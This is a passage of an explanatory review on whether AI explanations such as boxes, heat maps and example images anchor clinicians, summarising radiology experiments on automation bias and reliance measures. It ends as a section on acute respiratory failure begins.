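# Do AI explanations anchor clinicians? Experiments in radiology and intensive care

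## What the question means and how experiments measure it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in a patient's images, measurements or notes and returns advice a clinician can act on, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a marked finding or a drug dose. Many systems also show an explanation, which is anything on the screen meant to convey why the software gave that advice. Designers add explanations hoping that clinicians will use them to check the advice. But an explanation might also make clinicians stick to the software's answer and spend less time examining the patient or image themselves. Researchers have tested both possibilities in radiology and intensive care.

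Suppose an emergency doctor is reading the chest X-ray of a 70-year-old man with a cough and breathlessness. Software labels the image "pneumonia" and draws a box around a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. The box is a local explanation because it concerns this particular output on this image. A heat map, which colours the areas that counted most in the software's calculation, is also a local explanation. A global explanation concerns how the system works in general, and might be a typical image of what it labels pneumonia. Some newer systems give explanations in a sentence or two, usually about the individual case.

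Suppose the man really has heart failure. The film shows an enlarged heart and a little fluid at the base of both lungs, and his ankles are swollen. To find these signs, the doctor needs an independent review, meaning an examination that the AI does not direct. Two habits of mind can get in the way. Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first answer a person sees. An anchored doctor notices the large heart but settles on pneumonia with perhaps a touch of heart failure. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite such evidence. A doctor with this bias might read "pneumonia", prescribe antibiotics and never look at the heart. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Both habits can lead to the same wrong prescription, so researchers cannot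 distinguish them by recording only the prescription.

US law gives some weight to the hope that clinicians will check the advice. In 2016 Congress exempted certain decision-support software from medical-device rules. One condition, quoted in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that the software enable clinicians to "independently review the basis for the recommendations". The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, so it does not cover AI that reads X-rays. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration doubts that clinicians can do such a review when a decision is time-critical, as many in intensive care are.

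### Three predictions

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that explanations help clinicians catch errors. Clinicians already weigh conflicting test results, and an explanation gives them one more thing to weigh. If it shows that the software treated certain blood results as harmless, and the clinician finds those results worrying, the clinician has a concrete reason to distrust that output. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations of images are harder to interpret, because a single pixel, unlike a glucose value, means nothing by itself. When a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the software responded to the kidney or to something else in the same spot. By this argument, explanations should help more in intensive care, where many inputs are numbers in a record, than in reading X-rays.

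The best-known case against AI explanations in health care comes from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They accept that explanation methods can be useful in general, but object to their use for individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection, users too often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on unwarranted intuition. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that Ghassemi and colleagues also held that explanations should not substitute for rigorous validation.

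In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi argued that explanations could lead doctors to over-trust mistaken recommendations. She pointed to an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors from a model that showed its weighing formula than from one that showed nothing. She proposed reserving explanations for audits of the system and instead telling doctors when the model is likely to be wrong.

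Part of the trouble is that most explanations of complex models are approximations, which a separate method computes afterward. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with Ghassemi among its authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that an approximation cannot match the model completely, because if it did, the model would not be opaque. Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). In a passage quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they wrote that users come away with a false impression of understanding the model better, which they called "ersatz understanding".

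Cinà and colleagues reply that misuse is not a good reason to abandon explanations, just as many researchers' misuse of p-values is not a good reason to abandon significance tests. They propose training users and designing better interfaces. Whether an explanation helps probably depends a good deal on what the clinician can verify. A doctor can check whether the box on an image contains a hazy patch, but not whether the patch drove the software's output. So the box may help the doctor find the patch even when it doesn't explain the software's reasoning, though it won't direct the doctor's attention to the heart.

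Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, propose a way that doctors could over-rely on AI without trusting it too much. People judge a diagnosis against the alternatives they have in mind, and they can hold only a few under time pressure or a heavy mental load. Early AI advice brings one diagnosis to mind before the others. A supportive explanation, which gives reasons for that diagnosis alone, makes it even easier to think of and steers the search towards evidence that fits. The doctor may then study the hazy patch carefully and write down a coherent rationale, but still go wrong because they never considered heart failure. A shortage of alternatives could therefore look like blind acceptance, and two doctors who report equal trust in the software could rely on it quite differently.

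Pham and colleagues expect a different effect from a contrastive explanation, which names a plausible alternative diagnosis and the evidence that would distinguish the two, such as heart size and fluid on both sides. They also expect supportive explanations to narrow thinking most when clinicians see them before forming their own judgement. The paper sets out a theory and reports no new experiment. If the theory is right, whether explanations help may depend on their type and timing.

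Another possibility is that clinicians barely use explanations, though this idea comes more from a pattern in results than from researchers arguing for it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations added nothing over the advice alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lists two common kinds of explanation (similar examples, and the features behind an output) among the interventions that had no effect on how appropriately people relied on AI. But an average effect of zero is weak evidence that explanations go unused, because they can help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong, and these effects can cancel out.

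The table compares clinicians who see AI advice and an explanation with clinicians who see the same advice alone. The predictions about gaze are extrapolations from the arguments above. Eye trackers record gaze as fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and researchers take these as a sign of attention.

| View | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations help clinicians check | Clinicians follow it as often, or more often | Clinicians reject it more often | Moves between the explanation and the evidence, and still covers the rest of the image or record |
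| Explanations persuade | Clinicians follow it more often | Clinicians follow it more often here too | Settles on the explanation and whatever it marks; less time elsewhere |
| Clinicians barely use explanations | No change | No change | Few fixations on the explanation; otherwise the same |

Gaze data alone cannot show whether explanations anchor clinicians. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of staff rosters, explanations drew people's eyes away from the shift plan they had to judge, but acceptance of the advice did not change significantly. The eye movements are consistent with persuasion, although the decisions are consistent with disuse. An experiment therefore needs to measure both gaze and decisions, and to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

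### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

Advice is either right or wrong, and the clinician either follows or rejects it. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Accuracy combines the other two outcomes, right advice followed and wrong advice rejected, so it can stay the same while the counts of all four outcomes change. Here are invented results for two groups of doctors who each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 X-rays, with AI advice that is right on 80 of them.

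| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 76 | 64 |
| Rejects right advice (under-reliance) | 4 | 16 |
| Follows wrong advice (over-reliance) | 16 | 4 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Group A accepts nearly all of the AI's advice, while group B is selective. If an explanation made group B behave like group A, group B's accuracy would not change, but its over-reliance would quadruple.

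The overall rate at which people follow advice is no better as a summary. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if the AI is right in two cases out of three, and people follow it in two cases out of three, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which cases they follow it in. Schöffer et al., in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, complain that researchers nevertheless often conflate reliance with decision quality.

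Trust ratings are also a poor substitute, because a clinician can trust a system highly and still be unable to spot its errors. Yet most evaluations of explanations measure understanding, trust and performance, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025). Even among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis selected because they measured appropriate reliance, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople, so they offer limited guidance on clinicians.

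### The advice-only group and the first answer

An explanation nearly always comes with advice, which has a large effect of its own. Suppose doctors read 75% of a set of X-rays correctly when working alone, 50% of the same set when shown wrong advice, and 48% when shown wrong advice with a heat map. Researchers who compared only the unaided doctors with the heat-map group would find a drop of 27 points and might well attribute it to the heat map, which accounts for only 2 of them. An advice-only group, which sees the advice without an explanation, lets researchers separate the two effects. Pham and colleagues also ask researchers to vary three things separately: whether advice appears, what type of explanation comes with it, and when.

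A second problem arises when a study doesn't establish what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. If the doctor would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway, agreement with the software is no evidence of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. If the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the person either keeps the right answer or switches to the wrong one. If the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the person either corrects the mistake or keeps it. This method is stricter than the fourfold table above, which also counts cases where the doctor and the software independently made the same mistake as over-reliance. Over-reliance rates from studies with different definitions are not directly comparable.

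Recording a clinician's first answer requires sequential reading, in which the clinician looks at the case unaided before seeing the AI output. In concurrent reading, the output is there from the start. If Pham and colleagues are right, committing to an answer first gives the clinician time to think of alternatives. Sequential reading therefore lets researchers see whether the clinician switches answers, but it may also weaken the anchoring they want to observe.

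For concurrent reading, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers acceptance by comparing readers who see the AI's answer with a group that never does. If 40% of unaided readers disagree with the AI's answer on a film, but only 10% of readers who see that answer do, the advice has apparently reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. This is a group estimate, so it cannot identify which readers changed their minds.

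### Two formulas

When the answer is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure how far a clinician moved as well as whether they moved:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

An intensive-care doctor plans to give fluid at 100 ml/h. The software recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 150. The weight of advice is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25, so the doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the recommendation. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the initial answer, and 1 means the doctor adopted the advice. A negative weight means the doctor moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer, and erratic when the two are close. If the software had recommended 110, the same move to 150 would give a weight of 5.

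The formula doesn't measure whether 300 ml/h was good advice. A weight of 0.25 is too low if the patient needed 300 ml/h and too high by 0.25 if 100 ml/h was correct, so experiments have to average the weights for right and wrong advice separately. The effect of an explanation is then the difference in average weight between doctors who saw it and doctors who saw only the advice. A low weight is also ambiguous, because the doctor may have examined the advice carefully or may have anchored on their own first figure.

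For yes-or-no decisions, a second formula puts the benefit and the harm of an explanation on one scale:

Net effect of an explanation = p × gain when advice is right − (1 − p) × loss when advice is wrong

The net effect of an explanation is p × gain − (1 − p) × loss, where p is the share of advice that is right. The gain is the rise, in percentage points, in how often clinicians follow right advice, and the loss is the fall in how often they reject wrong advice, both compared with a group that sees only the advice. Suppose the gain is 4 points and the loss is 20. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the net effect is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = +1.6 points. If it is right 70% of the time, the net effect is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2 points. The same clinician behavior therefore makes the explanation look helpful with the more accurate AI and harmful with the less accurate one. If explanations help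 clinicians catch errors, the loss is negative and the second term adds to the benefit.

Mishra and colleagues found this pattern when 240 laypeople judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. With written explanations, people followed right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) and rejected wrong advice less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), though the second change was small enough to be chance. The formula predicts a rise in accuracy of 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or 2.95 points, and the measured rise was 2.92. The explanations led people to follow a fairly good AI more often, which counts as success by the usual measure, but there was no sign that they made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

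The formula gives every error the same weight, so an unnecessary scan counts as much as a missed collapsed lung, which no clinician would accept. The researcher also sets p by choosing the cases. Experiments often contain a much higher share of wrong advice than a hospital would see, because a system that errs once in fifty cases produces too few errors to study. The gain and the loss therefore apply to hospitals better than the net figure, which each hospital would have to recalculate with its own p. Even the gain and the loss may differ in a hospital, since a clinician who has not seen the software make a mistake in months may look less carefully than a volunteer who sees one every few cases.

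## Chest X-rays with marked regions, example images or no explanation

Doctors often follow wrong advice about a chest X-ray even when nothing on the image points to it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 265 physicians in the United States and Canada for *Do as AI say*. There were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each physician reviewed the same eight patient cases online. Each case included a short history, an X-ray they could enlarge and adjust, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two, which were chosen at random.

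Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labeled as AI, but neither they nor the other physicians followed it significantly more or less often than advice labeled as the radiologist's. Radiologists' accuracy was 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' accuracy was 38 points higher.

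The physicians said whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis. When it was wrong, any disagreement counted as accurate, even if the physician then named another wrong diagnosis, so "accuracy" on wrong advice is the rate at which physicians rejected it. About 28% of radiologists followed both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% followed both and 17% rejected both. Everyone else followed one of the two, so radiologists must have rejected about 50% of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 38%.

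Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who followed both wrong diagnoses as susceptible, and those who rejected both as critical. But chance alone would produce nearly the same split. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following each wrong diagnosis, a quarter of them would follow both and a quarter would follow neither. For the other physicians, the same calculation gives 39% following both and 14% following neither. With only two wrong cases per physician, the experiment can't reliably distinguish a susceptible physician from one who happened to get two difficult X-rays.

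The researchers suggest that physicians may have anchored on the advice or searched for features that fitted the proposed diagnosis. They note that doctors usually review a case before asking a colleague for advice, whereas here the advice was present from the start. The gap between right and wrong advice was especially wide for two patients whose abnormality was in a place that readers often miss, behind the heart or at the top of a lung. A physician who never looked there would have had no reason to doubt the advice. But some would have missed the abnormality without any advice, and we can't tell how many because the experiment had no unaided group.

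In the 2021 experiment, each wrong diagnosis came with a list of plausible findings that the researchers had chosen to support it. Such a list is partly advice and partly explanation. Because every physician saw one, the experiment can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the findings.

### Arrows on advice that was always right

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) used X-rays from the same eight patients to test a visual explanation. The 223 participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each saw four X-rays with arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis and four without arrows. All eight came with written findings and a diagnosis, so the X-rays without arrows served as an advice-only comparison. As before, some physicians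 believed the advice came from AI and others believed it came from a radiologist.

The analysis excluded two of the eight patients, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and the other because a technical fault removed the arrows. For the remaining six, arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the arrows had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

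The experiment doesn't show that arrows help only non-radiologists. The two groups' gains differ by only about 2 points, and the main statistical model did not test whether the effect of arrows depended on training. Radiologists also had little room to improve, since with arrows and the AI label they agreed with the right diagnosis 95% of the time. On the one patient whom physicians found much harder than the rest, arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have gained less because they had little room to improve, or because a radiologist who reads the written findings already knows where to look.

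Because the advice was always right, physicians were accurate whenever they agreed with it, and anything that made them more likely to agree would have raised their score. An arrow would have done this whether it helped them find a subtle abnormality or only made the advice look more authoritative. In terms of the net-effect formula, the experiment measured the gain when advice is right but not the loss when it is wrong.

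Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal adviser, and because they worried that one or two obvious errors among eight cases would lead physicians to dismiss the adviser altogether. They inferred that the 2023 participants would also have followed wrong advice, because agreement with correct, unmarked advice was similar in 2021 and 2023. They therefore did not take the result as evidence of safety.

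In the published model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.3 when the advice was attributed to a human radiologist. For advice labelled as AI, the factor was about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57, calculated from the model's coefficients). The difference could be chance (p = 0.14), but 2.3 should not be quoted as the effect of explaining AI advice.

### Boxes against example images

An experiment from Johns Hopkins University added wrong advice to this kind of comparison, but replaced the advice-only condition with a different explanation. Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, doctoral students in computer science, led the work, which was published in *Radiology* in 2024. The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that 132 of the 220 participants were radiologists. The others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Of all 220 participants,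 166 were residents, and the median time in practice was three years.

Each physician again read eight chest X-rays. Prinster's team took the patients and the advice from the work of Gaube's group, so although the three experiments included a fair number of doctors, they used very few images, all from the same eight patients.

Each case began with a short note on the patient's history. The physician then had to open the X-ray in a full viewer and could study it for as long as they liked. When they indicated they were ready, advice from a tool called ChestAId appeared beside the image, and they could still go back to the viewer. They then accepted the advice as written, modified it, or rejected it and wrote their own diagnosis. Finally, they rated their confidence and the usefulness of the advice. The eight pieces of advice came in random order, and two were wrong.

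Each physician was also randomly assigned to one kind of explanation for the whole session. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a global explanation, which in this experiment was a typical X-ray for the proposed diagnosis, with text saying that the tool had found the patient's image similar to it. No AI was involved; three radiologists drew the boxes and picked the example images to imitate what a good system would show.

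| Advice | Correct with boxes | Correct with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians were 7.5 percentage points more accurate with boxes than with example images, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit was concentrated in a few patients. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, accuracy was 97% with a box and 80% with an example image. For a broken rib, it was 64% with a box and 46% with an example image. For a collapsed right lung, it was 97% with either. A box seems to help most when the abnormality is easy to overlook. This makes sense because an example image shows what a broken rib looks like but not which of this patient's ribs is broken.

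With wrong advice, physicians did 2.5 points worse with boxes, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.39). The researchers warn that the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect here, since wrong advice made up only a quarter of the readings. A rough calculation that treats each reading as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 11 points worse with boxes to about 6 points better. The results also differed between patients. Physicians shown boxes were correct less often when the tool wrongly marked a pneumonia in a normal chest (21% against 39%), and more often when it labelled the broken rib as a lung nodule (22% against 6%), but each of these percentages comes from about 30 readings.

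The much larger finding is that physicians gave the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. RSNA warns that doctors may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area. That may be true, but the accuracy figures do not show that physicians did worse with a marked area than with an example image.

### Speed and "simple trust"

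The stronger evidence for that warning comes from timing. Physicians spent an average of about 19 seconds considering right advice with boxes and 23 seconds with example images. For wrong advice, the averages were about 20 and 24 seconds. Physicians were about four seconds faster with boxes in both cases, which isn't surprising, because comparing two X-rays takes longer than looking at a box on one.

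Prinster's team combined speed and agreement in a measure they called simple trust. It is the percentage by which the final diagnosis aligns with the advice, divided by the seconds the physician spent on it, with a negative sign if the physician diverged. A physician who agrees completely would score about 10 after 10 seconds and 5 after 20, while one who rejects the advice outright after 20 seconds would score −5. Scores near zero mean that physicians decided slowly, whether they agreed or disagreed with the advice. The team describes a high score as roughly "reliance without verification".

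Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that boxes may reduce under-reliance on right advice but increase over-reliance on wrong advice.

But the measure can rise without any change in what physicians decide. Suppose two groups both follow wrong advice three times out of four, so their average alignment is 75 − 25 = 50%. If one group takes 20 seconds and the other 24, their scores are roughly 2.5 and 2.1. The faster group appears to trust the advice more, although it follows wrong advice just as often. Since boxes are quicker to take in than example images, some of the reported difference probably arose this way.

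Quick agreement also doesn't prove that the physician skipped the check, because everyone had already looked at the X-ray before the advice appeared. A physician who had spotted the pneumonia unaided could agree within seconds, and so could one who had spotted nothing and accepted the marked region. Both would get the same score, so telling them apart would require a record of their first diagnosis or of where they looked.

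### Stated confidence and expertise

ChestAId also attached a confidence figure to each diagnosis, drawn at random from between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, physicians outside radiology did better with boxes than with example images only if the stated confidence was high (80% or more), while radiologists did so only if it was low.

Prinster's team suggests that boxes with a high confidence score especially swayed non-radiologists, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of example images with a low score. However, the explanations changed with the score. High-confidence boxes fitted the abnormality tightly and low-confidence boxes were looser, while high-confidence example images showed classic cases and low-confidence ones showed subtle cases. So a non-radiologist may have responded to the tight box and ignored the score.

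The pattern also covers only correct advice. A non-radiologist who accepts a real pneumonia marked with a tight, confident box might also accept a false one marked the same way, and that case matters most for anchoring. There were about 430 wrong readings, so dividing them by explanation, confidence and specialty would have left too few in each group to conclude much.

### When boxes come out ahead

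The two accuracy differences can go into the net-effect formula. The baseline here is the example image and not advice alone, so the result is the net effect of showing a box in place of an example image:

Net effect = p × 7.5 − (1 − p) × 2.5

Here p is again the share of advice that is right. The two terms cancel when p = 2.5 / (7.5 + 2.5) = 0.25, so boxes lead to more correct readings than example images when more than a quarter of the advice is right. At the experiment's rate of 75%, the formula gives 5.6 − 0.6 = +5.0 points. This matches the raw totals, in which physicians were correct in 75.7% of readings with boxes and 70.7% with example images. If the loss from wrong advice were 11 points, near the pessimistic end of the rough interval, the break-even point would rise to about 59%, but a hospital would be very unlikely to buy a system that was right less often than that.

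Average accuracy was higher with boxes than with example images, by a fairly comfortable margin. Whether boxes are safer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the AI is right 90% of the time, then in every 100 readings boxes add 6.75 correct answers where the advice is right and remove 0.25 where it is wrong. Following wrong advice would have to do 27 times as much harm as rejecting right advice to cancel the benefit. This assumes that boxes lower accuracy by 2.5 points when the advice is wrong. If they lower it by 11 points, the ratio falls to about 6, and the data can't distinguish between the two losses.

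A ratio of 6 is conceivable for some pairs of errors and absurd for others. In one of the eight cases, the patient had a collapsed left lung, and a physician who followed the wrong advice and diagnosed pneumonia would leave a potentially dangerous condition untreated. In the broken-rib case, following the wrong advice would probably lead to an unnecessary scan for a nodule. Rejecting correct advice can be just as serious, since a physician who dismisses a correct report of a collapsed lung misses the same condition.

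Because no group received advice alone, we can't tell whether the boxes helped or the example images hurt. If physicians given only correct advice would have been right 85% of the time, the boxes added nearly 8 points. If they would have been right 93% of the time, the boxes added nothing and the example images lowered accuracy, perhaps by drawing attention to differences between two patients. Gaube's group found in 2023 that adding arrows to correct advice raised agreement with it by 3 to 6 points for largely the same patients, which makes the first possibility more likely. These three experiments provide no comparable figure for wrong advice.

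The 2021 experiment is not an adequate substitute, although it showed physicians the same patients and the same wrong advice with no marks on the image. Those physicians rejected about 44% of the wrong advice overall, while physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment were correct only about 25% of the time. The 19-point gap can't be attributed to the explanations, because the experiments scored answers differently and had different participants. Gaube's group counted every disagreement with the advice as correct, whereas Prinster's team required the right diagnosis, which is harder.

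Finally, physicians looked at the X-ray before seeing the advice, but the researchers didn't ask them for a diagnosis first. The results are therefore compatible with anchoring, but they don't show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis for the wrong advice.

Radiologists chose the example images in this experiment, but a system in real use has to choose its own. *Deep prototype* methods make a prediction by comparing an image with stored examples. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of their use in medical imaging, proposes several tests for them, including whether the prediction changes when the example is removed and whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone. An example can affect the prediction without improving clinicians' decisions. There is little evidence on whether decisions improve. For example, one of the user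 studies in the survey had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert.

### Heat maps against advice alone

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, did include an advice-only condition with both right and wrong advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, but most were not radiology specialists. Each judged 80 X-rays online, 20 in each of four conditions, and the AI's suggestion was right 70% of the time. The suggestion named a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion appeared alone in one condition and with a heat map in another. The other two included written explanations.

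Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, which by itself would support the view that clinicians barely use explanations. Kayser and colleagues had also asked three radiologists to rate, from 1 to 7, how clinically correct each explanation was. This rating was separate from whether the AI's suggestion was right. A heat map could score well even when the advice was wrong if, for example, it marked an abnormal area that the AI had misnamed.

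When the quality of the heat map did not match that of the advice, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with advice alone (p < 0.05). Participants tended to reject right advice when the map looked poor and to accept wrong advice when the map looked sensible. So they treated the heat maps as evidence about whether the advice was right, which helped when a bad map accompanied bad advice.

This result complicates the idea that explanations simply anchor or simply help, because a poor heat map can make doctors less likely to follow wrong advice. The effect depends largely on how often the AI produces a map that looks wrong when its advice is wrong, and that depends as much on the system as on the doctor. The 4.9-point drop combines over-reliance with under-reliance, so it can't be entered into the net-effect formula as a loss.

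Participants also took longer with heat maps, averaging 39.6 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds with advice alone. The boxes at Johns Hopkins saved time only in comparison with example images, so that result doesn't show that visual explanations in general speed doctors up.

A smaller experiment with specialists suggests that extra information on the screen can cancel out the benefit of the AI's advice. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, had ten radiologists look for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. The radiologists read the set without AI and with three versions of the AI's output, with four weeks between readings so they would forget the images. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen X-ray with a nodule as more suspicious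 than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the radiologists saw | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, confidence score and marked image | 0.80 |

Only the text-only version differed significantly from no AI. The marked image always came with a confidence score, so its own effect is unclear. The version with the score but no marking did slightly worse still, so there is no reason to single out the marking as the cause. Radiologists had 25 seconds for each X-ray, according to the society's summary of the work by Tang and colleagues, which may have been too little time to use three kinds of output. Even so, eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version with all three.

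Preferences vary a good deal between formats. The 33 physicians and medical students surveyed in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) gave boxes an average of 3.7 out of 5 for ease of understanding. They gave heat maps 2.7, lower than the 3.2 for a diagnosis with no explanation. Participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues also ranked heat maps last, just behind advice alone.

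Wagner and Schlippe also showed each participant one right and one wrong diagnosis in each format. About half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most errors. But each format had only one wrong diagnosis, so the difference between formats may be due to which X-ray was paired with each format.

Two other experiments, both with very few readers, compared chest X-rays with and without boxes. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested six radiologists on AI results that were sometimes wrong. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read more accurately when a correct box was on the screen.

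### Heat map first, diagnosis afterwards

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded participants' first answers on X-rays of arms and hands before showing them any AI output. The 94 participants were 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and 54 radiography students. Most worked or studied in the United Kingdom or Ireland.

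The researchers used 21 examinations, each with two or more images, and gave every participant three chosen at random. For each image, the participant first said whether it showed an abnormality. A heat map then appeared, and the participant answered again and said whether the map had changed their mind. After all the images in the examination, the participant saw the AI's overall diagnosis, "abnormal" or "normal", with a percentage for its confidence, and gave a final answer.

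In most experiments the explanation arrives with the AI's advice or after it, but here participants saw the heat map first. The change after the heat map is therefore the effect of an explanation without the advice. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. It had done well on its original test images but badly on these hospital cases, and the researchers deliberately kept it to see how people respond to a weak system.

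| Group and AI diagnosis | First answer correct | After heat map | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Accuracy across all participants barely changed after they saw the heat map, rising from 52.2% to 52.8%, but it fell significantly for examinations that contained an abnormality. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of a wrist could well lead someone to dismiss a fracture they had seen elsewhere, although the researchers did not test this. They cite earlier work in which heat maps of this type proved too coarse to rely on for diagnosis.

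The AI's diagnosis had larger effects. Across the whole process, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The fall was 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers, which Rainey and colleagues take as a sign that students are more prone to automation bias.

Students also reported changing their minds more often than radiographers did, both after the heat map (23.5% of the time compared with 14.3%) and after the AI's diagnosis (32.7% compared with 19.3%). Radiographers might have judged the AI's output more critically, or they might have been anchored to their own first answer, which the researchers mention as a possibility when discussing radiographers' lower trust in AI. Their accuracy is some evidence of critical judgement, since they gained slightly more than students from right advice and lost less from wrong advice.

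The 13.4-point gain probably overstates the effect of the advice. Participants first judged each image separately, but their final answer covered the whole examination. A fracture may be visible only from the side, so "no abnormality" could be a reasonable answer for the front image and still count as an error. Before the AI's diagnosis appeared, participants saw all the images again and answered once more. The researchers left those answers out of the analysis, although the answers would have shown how much of the improvement came from seeing every view.

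The switching figures have a similar gap, because Rainey and colleagues inferred the direction of the switches from the change in each group's average accuracy. A net fall of 4.8 points could mean that about 5% of answers went from right to wrong, or that 15% did while 10% went from wrong to right. Over-reliance in the strict sense, abandoning a right answer for wrong advice, would be three times as common in the second case.

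The viewing conditions were also very different from a hospital's. Because of pandemic restrictions, participants used their own devices, and 43% read the X-rays on a phone, which may be why their unaided accuracy was little better than chance. People who can hardly see a fracture have good reason to consider another answer, so the switching rates may reflect small screens more than how radiographers would treat the same AI at work. Average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 5 over the three examinations, among both students and radiographers.

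## Acute respiratory failure and fetal ultrasound: adding an explanation to a prediction

A hospital patient with acute respiratory failure can't get enough oxygen, and doctors have to find the cause quickly because the common causes need different drugs. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics (drugs that remove fluid), and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, with steroids. Some patients have more than one of these. The 70-year-old whose heart failure looked like pneumonia could easily have acute respiratory failure.

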